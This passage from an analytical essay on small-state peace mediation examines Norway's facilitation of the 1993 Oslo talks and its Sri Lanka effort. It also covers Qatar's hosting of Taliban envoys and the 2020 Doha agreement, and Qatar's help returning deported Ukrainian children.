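| Disputes the parties cannot settle | Binding international arbitration | No arbitration |
| East Jerusalem | Part of the area under Palestinian self-rule | Not covered |

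Israel could do this because it had never formally agreed to the Sarpsborg text. Both sides had the right to retract, but that right helped Israel more because its leaders had not yet taken part. The PLO's own officials had revealed what it might accept, and Israel could keep that information while withdrawing what its academics had offered in return.

The Palestinians took Singer's text to Arafat and returned on 10 July with 26 demands. They again asked for outside arbitration and a vote for Palestinians in East Jerusalem, and they wanted roads under their control between Gaza and the West Bank. The Norwegians accused them of backtracking, though they had made no such complaint when Israel abandoned much of the March draft.

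### Holst on the telephone

Holst now became a mediator. On 13 July, under cover of an official visit, he met Arafat in Tunis, where the PLO had its headquarters. The Israelis had suggested questions for him to ask and told him which points they would not concede. When Arafat insisted on the roads, Holst proposed the phrase "safe passage", which promised very little. He then wrote to Peres that he had been "friendly but firm" and thought Arafat would accept the weaker wording. Rød-Larsen and Juul delivered the letter in Jerusalem and answered the Israelis' questions.

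After a second meeting with Arafat on 20 July, Holst expected the next round to succeed. Instead, the Palestinians held out on most issues. This surprised the Israelis, because the Norwegians had led them to believe that Arafat understood he had to compromise. Oman later made the same kind of mistake about Iran.

Savir saved the talks by offering mutual recognition if the PLO accepted Israel's text. The Israelis then waited for the Norwegians to bring an answer. On 18 August, with Peres in Stockholm on an official visit, Holst telephoned Arafat and settled the remaining points in about eight hours of calls. Peres would not speak to Arafat directly. Arafat was unhappy about discussing legal wording over the telephone in rather broken English.

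The two sides initialled the declaration in Oslo in the middle of the night on 20 August. Nasjonalarkivet's *Arkivene etter Oslo-prosessen*, a guide by Norway's National Archives, includes a video of the ceremony. The public knew nothing about the declaration until the end of August, when Holst called a press conference in Oslo and told the surprised journalists, according to the Norwegian government's *The core of Norwegian peace and conflict diplomacy*, a chapter of its 2024–2025 white paper on peace diplomacy.

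Publicity did not help the PLO. The two sides still had to agree on the letters of recognition, and Washington wanted a signing ceremony within two weeks. Holst's prestige now depended on a deal, during an election campaign in Norway. The Israelis were in no hurry. Holst passed the Palestinians a note suggesting that they give way, which made them suspect him of siding with Israel.

In the final letters, the PLO recognised Israel's right to exist in peace and security and renounced violence. Israel recognised the PLO as the representative of the Palestinian people and agreed to negotiate with it, but did not accept a Palestinian state. The declaration the two sides signed in Washington on 13 September set up limited self-rule and left Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders for later.

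### Why Norway carried Israel's terms

Waage's explanation starts from the fact that Norway could neither threaten Israel nor offer it anything it needed. Norway had more leverage over the Palestinians, because it could promise aid from Norway and other donors, hold out the prospect of recognition, and warn that the chance would not come again.

Norway also needed Israel's consent to stay involved. After the upgrade in May, Israel asked the Norwegians to stop telling Washington about the talks and said it would end them otherwise. Norway complied and deliberately misled its most important ally. This is Waage's best evidence that Norway depended on Israel's consent, since Norway is unlikely to have taken such a risk for a party it could safely annoy.

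Norway could therefore keep its role and get an agreement only by moving the PLO towards what Israel would accept. Waage finds that the Norwegians passed on what the Israelis wanted them to, and finds no evidence that they told the PLO where Israel might bend or which counter-proposals might work. During the telephone negotiations, Holst and his colleagues were with the Israelis and advised them, while Arafat had no foreign advisers in Tunis.

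Holst mainly wanted to protect the Norwegian project, and Waage does not think Norway acted out of sympathy for Israel. In the Oslo talks, Norway's need for standing gave it a reason to please whichever side could most easily end the talks, although Kydd thought this need could keep a mediator honest.

Waage's claim that Norway "invariably" acted on Israel's premises is too strong. In her own account, Norway pressed the Palestinian case when the whole agreement would otherwise have failed. Rabin still opposed including Jericho in the deal, but Holst warned Peres that Arafat would face an "impossible sales problem" without it, and Jericho stayed in. Holst's presence in May also helped the PLO get the Israeli officials it was demanding.

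It is also hard to know how much Norway's conduct changed the terms. The PLO was short of money and allies before the first meeting, and might have conceded as much without a mediator. Holst repeatedly told Arafat that this was the best deal he would ever get, but Arafat had little reason to believe him, since Holst would have said so whether or not it was true. Holst's reports to Peres may have mattered more, because Peres, who represented the stronger side, could learn from them where the PLO was likely to yield. Waage found no evidence that Norway gave the PLO comparable help.

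### Was a better agreement available?

People who took part in the diplomacy answered that nothing else was possible. Dennis Ross, who handled the Middle East for the State Department in 1993, told Waage that Norway "had to embrace the Israeli position" because there would have been no deal otherwise. Egeland told her that Norway's task was always to persuade Israel to negotiate, since the Palestinians were already "overeager". He also argued that an imperfect peace was better than a perfect war. In their view, Norway concentrated on what Israel would accept because that was the way to get the PLO into negotiations that Israel had refused for decades.

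Waage (2008), in *Postscript to Oslo*, accepts most of this. She writes that Norway probably could not have acted otherwise if it wanted a deal or even a role, and she points out that the PLO accepted Israel's terms just as Norway did. But she disagrees with the participants about whether such a deal was worth making. She thinks a powerless facilitator can obtain only what the stronger side allows, and that the result will be unfair and so will not last.

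She adds that giving both sides the same cars, hotel rooms and speaking time can hide the problem. The Norwegians took great care to do this, and it seems to have helped the Palestinian delegates feel like equals. But it gave them no more power to win concessions from Israel, and it may have made them trust the process too much.

The conclusion about lasting peace is the weakest part of the argument. The accord was fragile because it postponed the hardest questions and relied on goodwill to settle them. But its failure also had causes outside the Norwegian channel, including Rabin's murder in 1995 and violence by opponents on both sides. Waage says that only the international community or a superpower could impose a fairer settlement. Yet she found that the United States, which had the power to apply pressure, leaned towards Israel much as Norway did. A stronger mediator would have helped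 the PLO only if that mediator had been willing to pressure Israel.

### A few people and their papers

In 2001 the Norwegian foreign ministry commissioned Waage to study the channel and gave her access to its classified files. She found no papers from January to September 1993. They had clearly existed, because Peres and Beilin quoted from Holst's letters in their memoirs. Holst had died in January 1994, and his widow, Marianne Heiberg, said she had found none among his private papers. Waage relied on interviews and published extracts instead. When her report came out in 2004, Rød-Larsen and Juul attacked its conclusions, and Rød-Larsen said Waage had misquoted him and had no solid sources.

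A book by the journalist Odd Karsten Tveit then cited some 200 internal documents from the period and mentioned long minutes that Holst had written after meeting Arafat. Rød-Larsen and Juul had delivered those minutes to the Israelis too. When the National Archives asked for the papers in 2006, Rød-Larsen replied that they were private. He wrote that Fafo had organised the talks partly because both sides wanted to "avoid the reporting and filing routines which civil servants are bound by". The head of the archives thought no document from such a process could be private. The foreign ministry at first took the same view about its own staff, but in 2007 it declared the case closed.

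Academic cover had therefore kept the talks out of the state's own records as well as the newspapers. The gap in the records lasted three decades after any need for secrecy had ended, and it left the Norwegian public, which had paid for the channel, dependent on the recollections of the people who had run it.

Norway's economic crime police found the papers by accident in February 2026, in boxes in Rød-Larsen and Juul's cellar, while investigating the couple's connections to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (NRK, *Professor får sjå dokument frå Rød-Larsens kjellarbod*, 2026). The foreign ministry decided to release the documents, some of which were classified as secret (Piene, *UD vil frigjøre dokumenter fra Oslo-prosessen*, 2026). On 5 November the National Archives published several thousand pages from 1983 to 2003. The couple's lawyer said that they had consented and that the documents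 were not part of any criminal case (Batalden and Möhring, *Rød-Larsen og Juuls private Oslo-arkiv er offentliggjort*, 2026).

Waage predicted in 2008 that the missing papers would show "even more starkly" that the talks were conducted on Israel's terms, but the papers' absence could not prove this. Historians can now begin to check her prediction, although a small part of the collection is still closed for privacy or copyright reasons, according to the Nasjonalarkivet guide. Holst's own minutes would be the most useful evidence, because they could show whether he argued for Palestinian positions in conversations missing from the Israeli memoirs.

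In the popular Norwegian account, most of the credit goes to Rød-Larsen, Juul, Egeland and Holst. Waage agrees that the talks might not have happened without the friendly atmosphere that Rød-Larsen in particular created. But Arafat had been asking for a Norwegian channel for more than a decade, and nothing came of it until Israel's government and the PLO's fortunes changed. Individuals probably had less influence on whether Israel and the PLO talked than on what Norway did once they were talking. Rød-Larsen and Juul had left the bargaining to the parties, but Holst took part in it, and by August he had taken over most of Norway's role in the talks.

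### Sri Lanka: the same weakness, the opposite accusation

If Waage is right about weak mediators in general, Norway should have leaned towards the stronger side elsewhere too. Sri Lanka, its longest public failure, is a useful test. Norway helped the government and the Tamil Tigers agree a ceasefire in 2002, which stopped much of the violence for several years. After an election in 2005, the government relied increasingly on force, and in 2009 it destroyed the Tigers. According to the Norwegian government, Sri Lankan government forces killed at least 40,000 civilians, mainly Tamils, in the last months of the war.

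*Pawns of Peace*, an independent evaluation commissioned by Norway's aid agency and published in 2011, judged the effort largely a failure, though it counted the ceasefire as a real achievement. It attributed the failure mainly to conditions in Sri Lanka. Neither side was ready to make the compromises a settlement required, and rival Sinhalese parties won votes by attacking each other's concessions. The military balance then moved against the Tigers, especially after their commander in the east broke away in 2004, and the government came to believe it could win.

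The evaluators also criticized Norway. Both sides had accepted it because it was small and could not coerce them, and this left it with little influence when they broke the ceasefire. Norway also led the mission that monitored the ceasefire, so it was judging the parties' conduct while trying to keep their trust as a facilitator. The evaluators thought Norway should have withdrawn earlier, when the ceasefire had plainly collapsed.

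Both sides accused Norway of bias. Many Sinhalese thought it favoured the Tigers, partly because Norway treated a rebel group as an equal party and, as Svensson noted, helped the group prepare for negotiations. The Tigers complained that the foreign governments behind the process favoured the state. They had some grounds, because the United States and the European Union listed them as terrorists during the process. The EU listing also led Sweden and Denmark to leave the monitoring mission. Norway stayed, and in 2006 it stopped following the EU's terrorist list so that it could keep talking to such groups.

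The Sri Lankan case supports Waage's first two premises. Norway could not put much pressure on either side, and could work only as long as the government wanted it there. But her conclusion fits Sri Lanka less well. Norway did not spend those years pressing the Tigers to accept the government's terms, and its loudest critics accused it of helping the weaker side. One likely reason is that the two sides were much closer in military strength in 2002 than Israel and the PLO were in 1993. Another is that Sri Lanka's government never made the Tigers a final offer for Norway to deliver.

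A weak mediator may therefore fail an unequal negotiation in two ways. It may help the stronger side get an agreement on its own terms, as Norway did for Israel in 1993, or it may be unable to stop the stronger side from choosing military victory instead, as the Sri Lankan government eventually did.

### How Norway now describes its role

Norway's white paper promises "unbiased facilitation" but adds that "impartiality does not mean neutrality", because Norway will go on promoting democracy and human rights even when the parties object. The government also admits that it sometimes facilitates talks between parties who know it is not impartial. In 2011 it hosted secret talks in Oslo between the Libyan opposition and envoys of Muammar Gaddafi while Norwegian jets were bombing Libya. Gaddafi's circle trusted the Norwegian diplomats enough to come. The talks failed partly because other NATO members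 would not negotiate unless Gaddafi first agreed to resign.

The white paper sorts Norway's work into four roles.

| Role | What Norway does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contact diplomacy | Talks to each party and carries messages | The Taliban, the Houthis in Yemen, Hamas |
| Informal facilitation | Arranges meetings or indirect exchanges, often secret | Nepal, Serbia and Kosovo |
| Formal facilitation | Has an agreed role in negotiations, sometimes close to mediation | Israel and the PLO, Sri Lanka, Colombia |
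| Processes led by others | Supplies advice, money or a meeting place | Sudan, Ukraine |

The Norwegian government's guiding principle is ownership by the parties, who must take responsibility for the process and its results. This is a sensible rule for a country that cannot enforce anything, but it offers little protection to a weaker party, which may "own" an agreement only because it had no alternative. It also makes it easier for Norway to say that the parties were mainly responsible when an effort failed, as it does about Sri Lanka and Sudan.

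*What do we achieve?*, another chapter of the Norwegian government's white paper, lists seven negotiations in which Norway was a formal facilitator or a central informal one. It reports that six produced some kind of agreement, while the seventh, with the communist movement in the Philippines, is still going on. Only Colombia, Guatemala and Nepal reached comprehensive peace agreements. The Oslo process, the Sri Lankan ceasefire and a set of partial agreements in Venezuela did not settle the conflicts.

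That count is weak evidence of Norway's own effect. The government chose the cases and could include only those it could discuss publicly, and other states were also involved in several. The white paper discusses Norway's effect more candidly in the case of the Basque separatist group ETA, which gave up violence in 2011. ETA said that talks facilitated by Norway had influenced its decision, while Spain credited its police.

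Norway's peace work is cheap. The country budgeted 395 million kroner for peace and reconciliation in 2025, less than one per cent of what its foreign ministry spends on humanitarian work and development. The government openly lists "political capital" among its three goals for the work. It says that peace work helped Norway win a seat on the UN Security Council for 2021–22, and that American officials have often valued Norway's contacts with groups they could not easily talk to themselves.

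The government largely agrees with Waage about means of pressure. It writes that a facilitator often needs the backing of a strong player that can press the parties or offer them incentives, and that the United States has frequently filled this role. Norway could not count on that help in a dispute involving the United States itself.

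## Qatar and the Taliban: giving one side a home

Norway brought Israel and the PLO together for a few days at a time, whereas Qatar let Taliban envoys live in its capital, Doha, from about 2011. During the same period, American aircraft flew missions over Afghanistan from Al Udeid, a base outside the city.

It is hard to negotiate with an armed movement in hiding, because nobody can be sure who speaks for it. In 2010 NATO helped an impostor travel to Kabul for talks, believing that he was Akhtar Mansour, one of the Taliban's most senior leaders. An office abroad makes such mistakes less likely. It gives the movement's envoys a safe place where its enemy can reach them. Over the following months, the enemy can check whether the fighters do what the envoys promise. The host need not propose anything or even attend the talks.

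Hosting a group's representatives does not prove that they can commit their leaders. Brookings' *The Doha Portent* described the Taliban's 2013 team as reportedly loyal to the movement's leader, Mullah Omar, but Omar died in April 2013 and the Taliban hid his death until 2015. Amrullah Saleh, a former head of Afghan intelligence, said that the team's members flew to Karachi in Pakistan whenever they wanted to see their bosses.

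### The office of 2013

American diplomats first met a Taliban envoy near Munich in November 2010, at a meeting that Germany arranged and a Qatari representative attended. Khan (2013) writes in *Taliban office brings new hopes for reconciliation* that secret talks continued in Qatar until March 2012, when the Taliban broke them off and accused Washington of backing out of its pledges. Khan adds that the Afghan government had itself always insisted that the Taliban have an address.

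In January 2013 President Obama and the Afghan president, Hamid Karzai, issued a joint statement supporting an office in Doha for talks between Kabul and authorised Taliban representatives. According to the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula, a Qatari official said Qatar's decision to set up the office followed that statement. The American effort to get the office took two and a half years, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP).

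The office opened on 18 June 2013, and American officials said they would meet the Taliban "within days" (RFE/RL's *Afghan Taliban opens first office in Doha as U.S. plans talks* (2013)). But the Taliban had raised their white flag and put up signs for the "Islamic Emirate of Afghanistan", the name of the state they had run until 2001. Karzai had been in Doha a week earlier and warned the Qataris and the Americans against such symbols. He suspended negotiations with Washington on a security pact and refused to join any talks on those terms.

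James Dobbins, the American envoy for Afghanistan and Pakistan, said Washington was "outraged". It had protested to Qatar and asked for corrective measures, which Qatar took, according to AFP's *US 'outraged' over how the Taliban office opened* (2013). The plaque at the entrance came down and the flag flew lower, but VOA reported that a similar nameplate was still up inside. By July the Taliban had closed the office in protest. Their envoys stayed in Doha, where the Americans could still find them.

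The Taliban wanted recognition, so the sign on the door was part of the dispute between the two sides. A facilitator is supposed to be able to handle logistics without taking sides, but here signs and flags were more than logistics.

### Five prisoners for one soldier

The Taliban had held an American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, since 2009, and they wanted five of their men out of the American prison at Guantánamo Bay. The two sides had discussed an exchange in the earlier secret talks. In 2014 Qatari officials carried messages between them, and on 31 May the Taliban handed Bergdahl to American special forces in eastern Afghanistan. The five prisoners flew to Qatar.

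Qatar vouched for part of this deal. In a signed memorandum, it promised Washington to keep the five men in the country for a year and restrict their activities, and the emir gave Obama his personal assurance. The Taliban could not have made such a promise credibly on their own. The Americans could check it easily, since they only had to confirm that the men were still in Qatar.

A year may have been too short to reassure critics who feared that the men would return to the war. In 2018 all five joined the Taliban's political office in Doha and then took part in its negotiations with the United States.

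### The agreement of 29 February 2020

Those negotiations began in 2018. Khalilzad, who had met Iran's Zarif in Geneva in 2003, led the American side. Pakistan released Abdul Ghani Baradar, a founder of the Taliban, from custody in October 2018 at Washington's request. Baradar then took charge of the Doha office, which gave the Americans a counterpart with much more authority than the envoys of 2013. President Trump called the talks off in September 2019, after a bombing in Kabul killed an American soldier, but later allowed them to resume. The two sides signed an agreement after 18 months of talks, by Al Jazeera's (2020) count.

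Craft, the American ambassador to the United Nations, sent the text to the Security Council in *Letter dated 6 March 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020). The United States had about 13,000 troops in Afghanistan at the time, according to AP's *Read the full U.S.-Taliban peace deal* (2020).

| Promise | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The United States cuts its force to 8,600, its allies make proportional cuts, and they leave five bases | 135 days, or mid-July 2020 | Kept |
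| All remaining foreign troops, contractors, trainers and advisers leave | 14 months, or the end of April 2021 | Four months late, on 30 August 2021 |
| Up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners and up to 1,000 from "the other side" go free | 10 March 2020 | Largely complete by September 2020 |
| The Taliban open talks with "Afghan sides" | 10 March 2020 | Six months late, in September 2020 |
| The United States reviews its sanctions on Taliban members and seeks an end to UN ones | Target dates of 27 August 2020 (US) and 29 May 2020 (UN) | Both targets missed; American sanctions on the Taliban remain |
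| The Taliban stop al-Qaeda and others from using Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies, and do not host them | None | Not kept, according to the State Department |
| The Afghan parties discuss a permanent ceasefire | None | No ceasefire before Kabul fell |

The first troop cut did not depend on anything the Taliban did. The full withdrawal was tied to their "commitment and action" on terrorism, but the agreement did not specify who would judge this or how. It also did not require the Taliban to reduce their attacks on Afghan forces, although American officials later criticised them for not doing so.

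A troop level is much easier to check than a promise not to shelter terrorists. In July 2022 an American drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, at a house in Kabul. In mid-2026 the State Department still held that the Taliban gave terrorist groups safe haven, according to the Lead Inspector General's quarterly report to Congress, *Operation Enduring Sentinel and Other U.S. Government Activities Related to Afghanistan* (2026). But the same report cites an American intelligence estimate of fewer than a dozen core al-Qaeda members in the country, and the Lead Inspector General's report on late 2025 found no sign that al-Qaeda was rebuilding its ability to attack from there. The Taliban broke their promise not to host al-Qaeda, but the group seems much weaker in Afghanistan than Washington once feared.

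### How leaving out Kabul affected the outcome

The United States offended Israel, an ally outside the Muscat talks, by hiding the talks from it. In Doha, the United States negotiated its exit from the Afghan war without the Afghan government, which would have to go on fighting. The Taliban had refused to talk to it before settling with Washington, and the Americans accepted this in the hope that their agreement would lead to one between the Taliban and the Afghan government.

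The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American watchdog, conducted more than 80 interviews on why the republic fell. Its report *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022) lists the Afghan government's exclusion from the talks between the United States and the Taliban as one of six causes. The agreement's text helps explain why that exclusion did so much damage.

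The United States had promised things that only the Afghan government could deliver. That government held the Taliban prisoners who were to be released, and President Ashraf Ghani said the day after the signing that it had made no commitment to free them. He released them over the following months under American pressure, and so lost one of his best bargaining chips before his own talks with the Taliban began. The agreement also never names the Islamic Republic of Afghanistan. It refers to a "new post-settlement Afghan Islamic government", and so treated the existing one as temporary.

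The timetable gave the Taliban what they wanted most before they had to offer Kabul anything. When the Afghan talks opened in September 2020, the Taliban could expect to improve their position by waiting for the Americans to leave. Kabul was also inflexible. Although it was by then the weaker side, it insisted that the Taliban join the existing republic.

Afghan leaders also misjudged American intentions. Ghani's national security adviser, Hamdullah Mohib, told SIGAR that they had understood the withdrawal to be conditional, which was also what Khalilzad and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had said in public. Ghani had his own back channel to members of Congress and former American officials. Barnett Rubin, a former State Department adviser, believed that some of these people told Ghani the withdrawal was a bluff. None of them could make commitments for the American president, so the channel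 probably left Ghani worse informed than if he had listened only to the State Department.

In April 2021 President Biden announced that all American troops would leave by 11 September. That month American intelligence judged that the Taliban were confident of winning militarily. Over the next two months the Taliban took control of half of Afghanistan's 419 districts. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August, and Kabul fell nine days later.

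Observers disagree about how much of this to blame on the exclusion. Defense One (2025) reported that several senior American officials told SIGAR the agreement "ultimately sealed Afghanistan's fate" by undermining the government's legitimacy and emboldening the Taliban. But a 2022 article in *Responsible Statecraft* argued that Kabul's crisis of legitimacy was years old and that its exclusion was only the final straw. Turnout of just under 10% of eligible voters in the 2019 presidential election supports this view. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) also found that army units complained of ammunition and food shortages, and that Ghani kept replacing commanders, often with loyalists.

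The withdrawal probably mattered more than Kabul's exclusion from the talks. SIGAR had earlier blamed the army's collapse above all on the loss of morale after Trump made the deal and Biden confirmed the American departure, according to NPR (2022). Afghan soldiers would have lost American air support and the contractors who maintained their aircraft even if Ghani's envoys had signed the agreement. But if Kabul had taken part in the talks, it could have tried to link the withdrawal to a ceasefire, and would have had less reason to think that Washington was bluffing. The Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress set up to study the whole war, is not due to report until August 2027.

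### Host or author

The 2020 agreement mentions Qatar only as the place of signing. The preamble refers to "international witnesses", but only Khalilzad and Baradar signed, and no third state undertook to enforce anything. Qatar had vouched for five men in 2014, but the agreement did not require it to vouch for the Taliban's promises on terrorism. The Taliban demanded Kabul's exclusion, and the United States accepted it because it wanted to leave. The Taliban and the United States are therefore mainly responsible for the terms.

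Qatar could still have refused to host talks without the Afghan government, but the talks would probably have moved elsewhere, since the Americans and the Taliban had already met in Abu Dhabi in December 2018. Qatar also helped bring the Afghan sides together. In July 2019, it and Germany hosted a meeting in Doha between the Taliban and a group of Afghans that included government officials. The officials had to attend in a personal capacity because the Taliban would not meet them as a government. Qatar later hosted the formal talks between the Afghan sides.

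Qatar nevertheless had little reason to slow the United States down, because it needed American goodwill during its neighbours' blockade. As at Oslo, the host had most to fear from the parties that could end the talks. In Doha, those were the Americans and the Taliban, not the Afghan government. A host that depends on the parties at the talks has little incentive to speak up for one that is absent.

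Another charge is that hosting the Taliban made them legitimate. Brookings' *Why Karzai Suspended Negotiations After Taliban Opened Doha Office* argued that the flag and signs gave the Taliban the symbols of statehood when Kabul wanted the world to treat them as insurgents or terrorists. The United States and Karzai had both asked for the office (Naharnet's *U.S. Says Taliban Office in Qatar Must Not Be Seen as Embassy*), which is a good answer to the complaint that Qatar gave the Taliban an office at all, but does not justify the flag. Both wanted a place to negotiate, and Washington said explicitly that the office must not be treated as an embassy. However, Brookings described the Qatari decision as "blessed by Washington", so the Americans may share the blame for how the office opened.

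The 2020 agreement surely did more for the Taliban's standing than the flag did. The words "Islamic Emirate of Afghanistan" on a sign had been enough to stop the talks in 2013, but the United States now signed a document with that name in its title, adding each time that it did not recognise the emirate as a state. Hugo Llorens, a former American chargé d'affaires in Kabul, told SIGAR that talking to the Taliban alone supported their claim that the Afghan government was a puppet. The United States chose to talk to them alone, and that would have had the same effect in any city.

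### From host to protecting power

In 2013 Washington protested that Qatar was letting the Taliban look like a government. Eight years later the Taliban ran Afghanistan, the American embassy in Kabul was closed, and Washington asked Qatar to represent it there. The *Joint Statement on the Qatar-U.S. Strategic Dialogue* (2021), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an "Arrangement on the Protection of U.S. Interests in Afghanistan" among the accords signed on 12 November 2021. Qatar thus became the American protecting power, the role Switzerland has in Iran.

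Qatar was hardly a neutral choice. American forces run their counter-terrorism operations over Afghanistan mainly from bases in Qatar, according to the Lead Inspector General's report on late 2025. The Taliban still accept Qatari diplomats as representatives of the United States. Qatar built close ties with the Taliban by hosting their office and taking part in the 2020 talks, according to the Fiji Times' *Blinken says Qatar to act as U.S. diplomatic representative in Afghanistan*. Taliban leaders had lived in Doha for years, so Qatari officials already knew many of the people who now ran ministries in Kabul.

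Washington did use a neutral country, Switzerland, to help keep Afghan central bank reserves out of the Taliban's reach. In 2022 it set up a foundation in Geneva, with a Swiss government representative on the board, to hold $3.5 billion of the reserves. The fund had grown to more than $4.1 billion by March 2026 and had paid out nothing except its own expenses. A custodian of money has to be trustworthy, but it matters little whether it can reach Taliban ministers.

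Much of Qatar's work as protecting power is routine, like Switzerland's in Tehran. In the first half of 2026, Qatari officials visited detained Americans and delivered emergency passports. Qatar has also helped free detainees, which is politically more valuable. Five Americans came home from Afghanistan in 2025. George Glezmann, an airline mechanic the Taliban seized in 2022, left in March under a deal that Qatari negotiators helped broker, according to ABC News' *American man held by Taliban for over 2 years released*. Amir Amiry followed in September.

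The United Arab Emirates also mediates with the Taliban. On 9 March 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio designated Afghanistan a "state sponsor of wrongful detention", which allows further sanctions and travel restrictions. Fifteen days later the Taliban freed Dennis Coyle, a researcher they had held for more than a year. He flew to Abu Dhabi on an Emirati jet, and Rubio credited the United Arab Emirates with helping to secure his release and thanked Qatar for its support (The National's *UAE helps secure release of American held by the Taliban* (2026)). The timing suggests that American pressure may have mattered as much as either broker. The United States did not lift the designation in return, according to Reuters' *Afghan Taliban releases American detainee Coyle after US censure* (2026).

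Washington is still looking for other Americans, including Mahmood Habibi, a businessman who disappeared in 2022, and Paul Overby, a writer missing since 2014. The State Department accuses the Taliban of holding Americans to win the release of an al-Qaeda operative from Guantánamo. If that is true, the Taliban may have learned from the Bergdahl exchange that American prisoners are worth keeping. The United States would have faced the same risk with any other broker.

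The channel's agenda has also narrowed. In the first half of 2026, American officials talked to the Taliban about detainees but held no direct talks with them on counter-terrorism, the subject of the Taliban's main promise in 2020. The American unit that handles Afghan affairs works from the embassy in Doha. By 12 June, 14 of the unit's 15 staff were under orders to stay away because of the war with Iran.

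Other governments still use Doha to discuss Afghanistan. In early December 2026 the UN was preparing a meeting there with envoys from 30 countries, according to Ariana News' *UN to convene Afghanistan meeting with envoys from 30 countries in Doha* (2026). An official from the Taliban's foreign ministry was also invited to the Doha Forum, an annual conference.

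## Qatar and the return of Ukrainian children

The agreement that Qatar hosted in 2020 dealt with ending a war. Qatar has taken on a much smaller task between Russia and Ukraine, repeatedly working to return individual children to their relatives while the fighting went on.

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia moved children out of the areas it occupied and placed many of them with Russian families or in institutions. Kyiv says Russia took about 20,000 children without the consent of their families or guardians and calls this a war crime. Moscow says it was protecting vulnerable children from the war. In March 2023 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for President Putin and his children's rights commissioner, Maria Lvova-Belova, for unlawful deportation. Qatar had to arrange children's returns through Lvova-Belova despite the warrant against her.

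### One return, step by step

Kyiv asked Qatar to mediate, and Qatari officials held months of secret talks with the Ukrainian and Russian governments. The first four children went home in October 2023. A Qatari official described their return to Reuters as a test of the system (Gulf Today carried the report). Lvova-Belova gave Qatari diplomats a short list of names, and the diplomats checked each child's identity. One of the four was a seven-year-old boy who had ended up in a Russian children's home, separated from his mother. He met his grandmother at the Qatari embassy in Moscow on a Friday and was back in Ukraine by Monday, having travelled through Estonia.

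According to Qatar News Agency's March 2024 article *Qatar Announces Successful Mediation Reuniting New Batch of Children with Their Families*, Qatari officials obtain the family's approval, verify identities, coordinate with humanitarian organisations, see to medical needs and arrange the journey. Qatar's embassy in Moscow hosts the children before they leave for Ukraine. Qatari representatives also help children travel through Belarus from Ukraine to relatives in Russia.

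The route depends on the case. Qatari diplomats planned to escort the first children across the border with Estonia, Latvia or Belarus, or to fly them to Qatar on a chartered jet. When six more children were to return later that year, the diplomats escorted one family to Moscow, and the family then went home through Belarus (Babel's *Russia agreed to return six more deported children to Ukraine*). Some families go to Doha to recover. In the spring of 2024, Qatar was hosting 20 Ukrainian and Russian families, according to Al Jazeera's *Qatar hails mediation ‘milestone’ as it hosts freed Ukrainian, Russian kids*. President Zelenskyy said that 16 Ukrainian children were there for "medical, mental, and social recovery".

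The two governments have to take very little on trust under this procedure. A grandmother can confirm who the child is, and everyone knows within days whether the child has arrived. If one side cheats, the other loses only that one case and can stop cooperating. Qatar vouches for identities and a safe journey, which is much easier than vouching for the Taliban's promises on terrorism would have been.

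The drawback is that each return has to be negotiated separately. In June 2026 Ukraine's human rights ombudsman, Dmytro Lubinets, said each child needed its own documents and talks, and sometimes a new route or another country's help. According to Ukrinform's *В Україну вдалося повернути 2274 депортовані Росією дитини*, he thought Russia's position made a single mechanism impossible.

The procedure also works best for children with a relative looking for them. In August 2025, for example, Russia returned two boys whose mothers were waiting in Ukraine and a girl whose father lived there. But most of the deportation cases that Ukraine has reviewed involve orphans and children deprived of parental care, according to the Council of Europe's *Overview of the ongoing initiatives and efforts on the international stage* (2026). Some of them have grandparents or adult siblings who could claim them.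 For the rest, the only claimant may be the Ukrainian state, and a system for reuniting families does little to help them.

### What the different counts measure

Within a few days of each other in August 2025, Qatar, Ukraine and Russia published different totals for children returned or reunited with relatives. Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said Qatar had reunited 107 children with their families since its mediation began (*Qatar Announces the Success of a New Phase of its Mediation Mission*, 2025). Ukraine's ombudsman, Dmytro Lubinets, said Qatari mediation had brought back 83 (Ukrinform's *Qatar mediates return of 83 Ukrainian children taken to Russia*). Russia's children's rights commissioner, Maria Lvova-Belova, counted 26 children reunited with relatives in Russia and 115 who had gone to Ukraine or other countries, a total of 141 (The Moscow Times' *Russia Returns 3 Ukrainian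 Children With Qatari Mediation*).

These figures are compatible, because Qatar counts children going in both directions, while Lubinets counts only those who returned to Ukraine. Their totals differ by 24, which is close to the 26 children Lvova-Belova counted as reunited with relatives in Russia. Her other figure is higher than Lubinets's because it includes children who went to third countries, and probably some who travelled without Qatar's help. The governments also differ on who is a child. Russia and Ukraine described that month's group as three children and a young man, but Qatar counted four children.

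Qatar's total combines children returned in both directions, which can make the two sides look as if they were doing the same thing. Kyiv rejects the Russian term "child exchanges" because it says it has not abducted any Russian children.

The Council of Europe's overview has a newer figure for Qatar's returns, and UNN's *Возвращение детей и пленных является главным измерением дипломатии* has a newer figure for the deportation cases Ukraine has confirmed. Lvova-Belova's latest totals are in Мамров's *Львова-Белова* (2026), a report for the Russian state outlet Vesti. Ukraine's latest totals are in Stanovych's *Ukraine has returned 2,881 children Russia deported or forcibly transferred since 2022* (2026).

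| What the figure counts | August 2025 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian children returned with Qatar's help | 83 | 87 (May 2026) |
| Children reunited through Qatar, in both directions | 107 | — |
| Children reunited with relatives in Russia, by Lvova-Belova's count | 26 | 32 (September 2026) |
| Children reunited with relatives in Ukraine or other countries, by Lvova-Belova's count | 115 | 145 (September 2026) |
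| All children returned to Ukraine, by Kyiv's count | 1,564 | 2,881 (December 2026) |
| Cases of deportation or forced transfer, by Kyiv's count | More than 19,000 | 20,610 (August 2026) |

The last row includes some children who have since returned, so subtracting one total from another does not give the number still missing. Independent evidence also suggests that most have not come back. A United Nations commission of inquiry documented 1,205 cases and reported in March 2026 that 80% of those children had not returned. It found that Russia had set up no system for returning them, as the UN human rights agency had also complained in October 2023.

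Qatar accounts for only about 3% of the children who have returned. Save Ukraine, a Ukrainian charity, has helped bring back more than 1,270. It finds children through a hotline, their families, and children who have already come home.

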